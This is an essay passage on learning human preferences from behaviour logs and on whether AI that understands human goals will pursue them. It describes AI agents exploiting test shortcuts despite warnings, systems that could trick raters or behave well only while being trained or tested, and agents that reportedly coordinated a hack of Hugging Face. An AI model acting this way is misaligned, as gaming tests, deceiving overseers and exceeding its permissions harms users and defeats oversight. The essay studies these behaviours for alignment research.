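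The method can't identify the missing fact, and it assumes that the doctors knew what they were doing. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors would reach the opposite conclusion from the same log. The smoker's case has the same problem, but in the hospital a researcher may be able to find the blood pressure readings.

Logs also record only choices among the available options. If a village has no bus, every trip to town will be by car, whether or not the villagers like driving. A program that wrongly assumed there was a bus would infer that they dislike buses. Tran and colleagues point out that even when the options exist, researchers don't know which routes a traveller considered. Milli and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Twitter. Their participants might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents, but the twenty or so tweets each person saw may have included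 few of them.

Many people never appear in a log. Google's trips came from people using its navigation mode, which drivers who know a good shortcut may not turn on. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This is a sensible way to remove bad data, but it would also exclude someone who drove around the lakes all Sunday for pleasure, so the choice of filter already reflected a judgement about what driving is for.

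The people missing from an engagement log may be the ones with the most to complain about. If Ben quits the platform because he can't control his viewing, he stops appearing in the data. The remaining users' average session might still look healthy, or even get longer.

Finally, the system that keeps the log may have influenced the behaviour it records. Many of the drivers in Google's data were presumably following the app's directions, so their routes reflect its recommendations as well as their own preferences. If the older method produced those directions, the test should have favoured it, which makes the new program's success more impressive. On Twitter, the ranking affects which accounts people discover and follow, and therefore what they see in the newest-first list that Milli and colleagues used for comparison.

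Chatbots can have this effect within minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a values questionnaire. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any values.

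Those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and power, and less to their obligations to others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI. If a company had inferred these people's values from what they said just after chatting, it would partly have measured the effect of its own product.

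### Learning more than the logs contain

One remedy is to ask people what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after a session and checking whether satisfaction rises with its length. Their formulas give these average benefits for Anna and Ben:

| Videos watched in the session | Anna's net benefit | Ben's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 0.3 |
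| 20 | 53.3 | −9.3 |

A modest number of honest survey answers about long sessions would distinguish two users who would look the same even in unlimited viewing data. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using the answers mainly to decide how much to trust the clicks.

But people's stated wishes can have unwelcome effects too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as Twitter's list did.

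Asking people what they want also reveals disagreements that no single setting can resolve. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) classified the values people mentioned when describing the AI they would like. Everyone who mentioned truthfulness was in favour of it, but of those who mentioned human likeness, 57 per cent wanted it, 33 per cent did not and 10 per cent had mixed feelings. An assistant designed for the average of these answers might be slightly human-like, and perhaps none of these people asked for that.

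One compromise is to combine what people say with what they do. Milli and colleagues describe earlier work that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with, and helps predict, what people say they want. They also tried a variation on their own list, in which they favoured tweets without hostility towards the other side when a participant liked several tweets equally. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the list with tweets from the participant's own side. The improvement came from the researchers' view of what is good for political debate, which they had not learned from the participants' clicks or answers.

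Companies can also change what they offer and see how people respond. Suppose a platform paused after every video, so that the reflective side always decided whether to go on. Anna's average session would fall from 6 videos to 5, and Ben's from 6 to 2, so the platform could tell them apart without a survey. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn from autoplay similarly. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to resist. They add that such conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about how a pause or autoplay affects people, which can't be learned from the data.

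Tran and colleagues explain that testing a program on unseen trips measures only how well it predicts. To find out whether it has recovered travellers' preferences, researchers need either interventions, such as a new toll, or simulated travellers whose preferences they already know. Tran and colleagues found that transport research still has limited evidence from real interventions. Economists often have to rely on simulation as well. Rawat and Rust describe a study which calculated that Denmark could increase revenue, reduce pollution and make most citizens better off by lowering its tax on new cars and raising its petrol tax. Only a real change in the taxes would show whether the study's model of Danish drivers was right.

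When none of this settles what someone wants, a system can at least remain uncertain. The model that Yun and colleagues tested was sometimes overconfident. One participant had written that she lived as though she was embarrassed to exist. With a stated confidence of 95 per cent, the model rated avoiding public shame as extremely important to her, 6 out of 6. She had rated it 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

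Uncertainty is useful because it gives a system a reason to ask. Suppose a user is equally likely to be like Anna or like Ben, and the platform is deciding whether to add the pauses. They would raise Anna's benefit from 14 to 15 and Ben's from 2 to 6, but the irritation would take 2 off each per session, leaving Anna with 13 and Ben with 4. Without knowing which kind of user it has, the platform can expect a benefit of 8.5 with pauses and 8 without them. If it could find out by asking, it would use pauses only for someone like Ben, and the expected benefit would be 9. Asking would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the user's benefit by less than 0.5 per session. A platform that was certain all its heavy users were like Anna would have no reason to ask.

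## Would a system that knows human goals serve them?

Suppose the video platform learned that Ben finds it hard to stop watching. A platform designed to help him would add the pauses, while one designed to increase viewing time would make the videos more gripping. Both would understand equally well what was good for him. The second would even need that understanding, because Ben would leave if the videos became too gripping.

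In decision theory, a standard agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. P is what the agent expects to happen, and U is how much it wants each outcome. Learning what Ben wants improves P. It leaves U alone unless the system's design or training connects the two. The probe in orbit could likewise work out exactly what people want and do nothing about it.

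### A genie that understands the wish

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that can bring about almost any outcome but understands nothing. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The machine doesn't take instructions in English, so he asks it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. He also cares about her health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog, and a wish that leaves out any of these could go wrong.

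An intelligent machine would presumably know what a person meant by a wish. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted this in 2013 but denied that the machine would therefore grant the wish as intended. He argued that a superintelligence could understand the wish better than the person making it and still pursue whatever goal its programmers had given it. The programmers might tell an early version to adopt human values once it was clever enough to understand them. But they would have to express that instruction in terms the early version could already follow, and if they got it slightly wrong, the later version would have no reason to correct the mistake.

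Developers now mostly train AI systems instead of writing out goals for them, but the same gap can appear. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". One kind of system aims to hear the word as often as possible, so it would trick the owner into saying it. Another kind treats the word as a clue to something else, which is its goal. Tricking the owner would only make the clue less reliable, just as listeners learn less from "some roads are open" if the newsreader says it whether or not it is true.

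A reader of the notes objected that the owner's comments don't specify which of these two kinds of system it should be. Both kinds predict the same comments until one of them finds a way to influence the owner. The designer therefore has to build the system to treat the word as a clue, or hope that it learns to do so in training.

### Pointing at what a model already knows

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason for hope. A model that predicts people well must contain information about what they value, since their values affect what they do. But that information is hard to find. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody could point to the part that represented those values.

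The same is true of trees, but neural networks that learn only to predict often represent trees simply, such as by the activity of one artificial neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because the concept "tree" summarises everything about a tree that matters at a distance. The exact position of each molecule makes no predictable difference to anything far away, so a model with limited capacity does better to ignore it. Human values might be part of a similar summary of people, as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that prediction would produce a simple representation of human values.

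If a system already had a representation of human goals, later training would be easier. Developers could collect examples of what people want, and the system could score well on them by using that representation. It would not have to build a theory of human values from those examples alone, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

But the examples come from people who make mistakes. Suppose raters judge 100 medical answers and wrongly approve five that sound confident. A system could assume that raters approve whatever is good for the patient but occasionally slip, or it could learn exactly what impresses them. The second theory fits all 100 judgements. If the first allows for slips 5 per cent of the time, the judgements favour the second by about 29 bits. A simplicity prior would still favour the first if describing the raters' habits took more than 29 extra bits. With 1,000 judgements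 of the same kind, that threshold rises to about 286 bits. Collecting more data could therefore shift a system's aim from helping patients to impressing raters.

Wentworth therefore thinks the examples must be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected them, and he isn't sure that any data meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it does gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall estimate was about 10 per cent. He thought the most likely failure was deception, by which he meant that people would keep any system that appeared to work, even if it didn't.

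A smoker's conflicting goals pose a further difficulty. Even if a model had simple representations of his craving, his regret and what he tells his wife, someone would still have to decide which of them the system should act on. The hope of getting a system to serve his wish to avoid lung cancer is more realistic, because nearly every method of asking him would reveal that wish.

### A translation nobody can check

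Raters are least useful when they can't tell whether an answer is right. In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which nobody can tell. Developers have a lot of text in English and in Klingon, the language of an alien species in *Star Trek*, but no translations and nobody who speaks both languages. They train a model to predict the next word in both languages until it is fluent in each. The model has probably learned enough to translate at least roughly, but the developers still need a way to get it to do so.

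People could give a language model the beginning of an English sentence that says what a Klingon phrase means and let it finish. But the model is trained to predict what an English writer would put next, so if human scholars would misunderstand the phrase, the best prediction would repeat their mistake.

They could instead reward good translations. But a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English versions is better, and may well choose the more fluent one.

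They could also have two models argue in front of a judge. Suppose one says "qapla" means a great success and the other says it means a minor one. Each can quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is only weak evidence, and the models may also disagree about the other words in it. The knowledge that would settle the matter is spread across everything a model has read, so it can't set out its reasons in a few steps.

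Christiano suggested training a helper to explain Klingon to a person, who then tries to predict the next Klingon word. Good explanations should improve the person's predictions, but the helper could also just tell the person the next word. To prevent this, developers would need a way to favour helpers that explain. Christiano called the whole idea a vague hope.

Methods for translating without a key search for translations that make sense. This is useful, but Christiano wanted the best translation the model can produce, and a sensible translation may not be that one. The same problem arises whenever a model has learned something that its users don't know. If it predicts that a business plan will make money, based on patterns in millions of documents, they may have to either trust the prediction or ignore it.

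Human wants are an easier case than Klingon in that people know something about what they want. A user can usually tell whether an assistant has booked the right train, though she may find it harder to judge whether its pension advice will suit her in thirty years.

### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was giving sensible answers to many moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares more optimistic.

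Barnett accepted that Soares and his colleagues had always distinguished understanding human values from caring about them. But he claimed they had also expected difficulty with an intermediate task, building a function that people could consult to find out how good any outcome was. Understanding human values would not be enough for this, because a system that understood them might still lie or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked how good an outcome was, nearly as reliably as an ordinary person. As evidence of the earlier pessimism, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey orders it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

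Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them harder to get into a system's preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since the bearings might be part of the design but were never the obstacle. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

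The historical record partly supports Barnett. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", because no training data could fully convey a category such as "good". One of his defenders replied that the question was whether an AI would grasp the category early enough for people to shape its goals. GPT-4 is some evidence against that worry too, since it understood a great deal while still far from superintelligent, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had predicted it.

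It is less clear how much a model like GPT-4 helps. One participant summarised Barnett's idea as a short program that asks the model what is good. Another pointed out that a program that phones a random number and asks whoever answers would be just as short. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model inside the system could have the same information as the system.

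Soares objected that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas are a weak test. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but a model rates it as excellent. Someone who asks the model about ten plans will almost certainly not come across such a plan. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand, and may well choose one. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky's own essay had set ordinary people's judgements as the standard. That is a fair point about the essay, but it doesn't make those judgements safe to maximise.

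The participants also disagreed about why caring should be harder to produce than understanding. One argument was that a system has to correct its false beliefs to make good predictions, but it doesn't have to correct unwanted goals. It could be an excellent chemist without caring about people. A critic replied that developers control the training and can penalise unkind behaviour as easily as false statements. But a system that wanted something else, and understood that it was in training, could behave kindly to avoid the penalty.

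Another participant argued that better understanding doesn't necessarily favour the right goal. In a weak model, specifying "do what is good for people" might take 200 bits, and "do what raters approve of" 190. In a stronger model with clearer concepts of both, they might take 20 and 10. Human values would then be far easier to specify, but a simplicity prior would still favour rater approval by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. GPT-4's moral knowledge would be more reassuring if it had narrowed that gap, but nobody in the dispute had measured it.

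### Recognising what someone wants and doing something else

Researchers can measure a smaller gap, between what a model has worked out about a user and how it replies. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied people who share something they have made, some of whom want recognition and others criticism. In one pair of messages, both people present a birdhouse in identical words, but one first says that they don't usually share their work and are proud of this piece, while the other first asks for blunt criticism.

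Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each wish, and recorded the model's internal activity just before it replied. Kwon then trained a linear probe, a simple program that classifies this activity using a weighted sum, to identify which wish the person had. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth. In a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the probe was right every time. A program that only counted words was right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, so the probe wasn't just picking up telltale words.

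The probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time across six models even when the person never stated the wish, compared with 65 per cent for word counts. For example, someone might say that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going in their portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny.

To see whether the models acted on the wish, Kwon counted how often their replies to people who wanted recognition contained no feedback. He then used a technique called steering, adding the pattern associated with that wish to each model's internal activity, and counted again.

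| Model | Replies without unwanted feedback (per cent) | With steering (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The probe detected the stated wish perfectly in all six models, but three of them often offered feedback anyway. A program identified these offers by their wording and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 88 per cent of a sample of 60 replies. Telling the smallest Qwen model what the person wanted raised its score from 65 to 93 per cent, but telling it to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45 per cent, apparently because this encouraged it to help.

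These are small models, and Kwon could study them this way only because their internal workings are open to inspection. A model with 32 billion parameters did better than the worst three, at 78 per cent. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest and did best. The steering was also fairly crude, because in two of the Qwen models it suppressed most of the criticism that other people had asked for.

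The results fit Wentworth's first step quite well, because they show a simple representation of something people want. They also show that such a representation need not control behaviour. But they are weak evidence of the rival goals Bensinger had in mind, because an assistant that offers unwanted tips on a birdhouse may just have a habit left over from training.

### Shortcuts that agents knew about

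More capable systems also act against instructions they appear to understand. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents build programs that predict numbers or categories from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut. In one, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up that source's earlier results instead of learning a general rule. Looking them up raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources.

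In half of the runs, the instructions warned against shortcuts of this kind. The agents still took them 54 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the warning. The effect varied a lot between models. With the warning, the rate fell from 62 to 38 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but rose from 51 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clear example of knowing and not complying. It took the shortcut in 65 per cent of the runs with a warning. Prasad and colleagues also had an AI judge read the transcripts of runs that two other judges had both classed as cheating, including runs without the warning. In every Claude Sonnet transcript, the AI judge found signs that the agent was aware of the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method. For five of the other six agents, it found such signs in at least 88 per cent of the transcripts.

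The agents were also told to get the highest public score they could. Without the warning, taking a shortcut was arguably a literal way to obey. Agents that received the warning had two conflicting instructions and often followed the one about the score. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behavior without any secret ambition. But the agent's understanding of the shortcut didn't help the person who wanted a program that worked on new data.

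*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a more serious incident, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face over several days.

### What more records could change

Records of human behaviour support the hopeful view most strongly at its first step. Kwon tested versions of two models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The probe identified people's wishes from these models' activity 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary text was evidently enough for the models to learn to represent those wishes, without anyone labelling what each writer wanted.

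Records are a less reliable guide to which of a person's concerns a system should serve. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient values explanations or that they like family doctors.

The study gave nine language models 5, 20 or 40 choices of this kind, in which an underlying value always coincided with a superficial feature such as formal language. It then separated the two and asked what the same person would choose. The models went by the value only 30 per cent of the time. When told to go by the value, they did so somewhat more often, but still less than half the time.

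Neither answer was strictly wrong, because both theories fitted every choice the models had seen. The 30 per cent figure reflects what these models tend to assume when the evidence fits both theories. A single choice of a chatty surgeon over a brusque family doctor would have been more informative than any number of choices of chatty family doctors. A large and varied log may contain such choices, and developers could also ask people to make them.

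Logs of an AI system's actions aren't enough to establish whether it has adopted human goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to machines as well as to people. A system that wants to help and one that wants high ratings will leave the same record as long as helping is the best way to earn high ratings. People have an advantage over the probe in orbit, because they can look inside the system and set up situations in which the two goals lead to different actions. Prasad and colleagues' shortcuts did this for the goals of scoring high and working honestly. Such a test is less informative if the system can tell it is being tested, because a system that wants high ratings would then have a reason not to take the shortcut.
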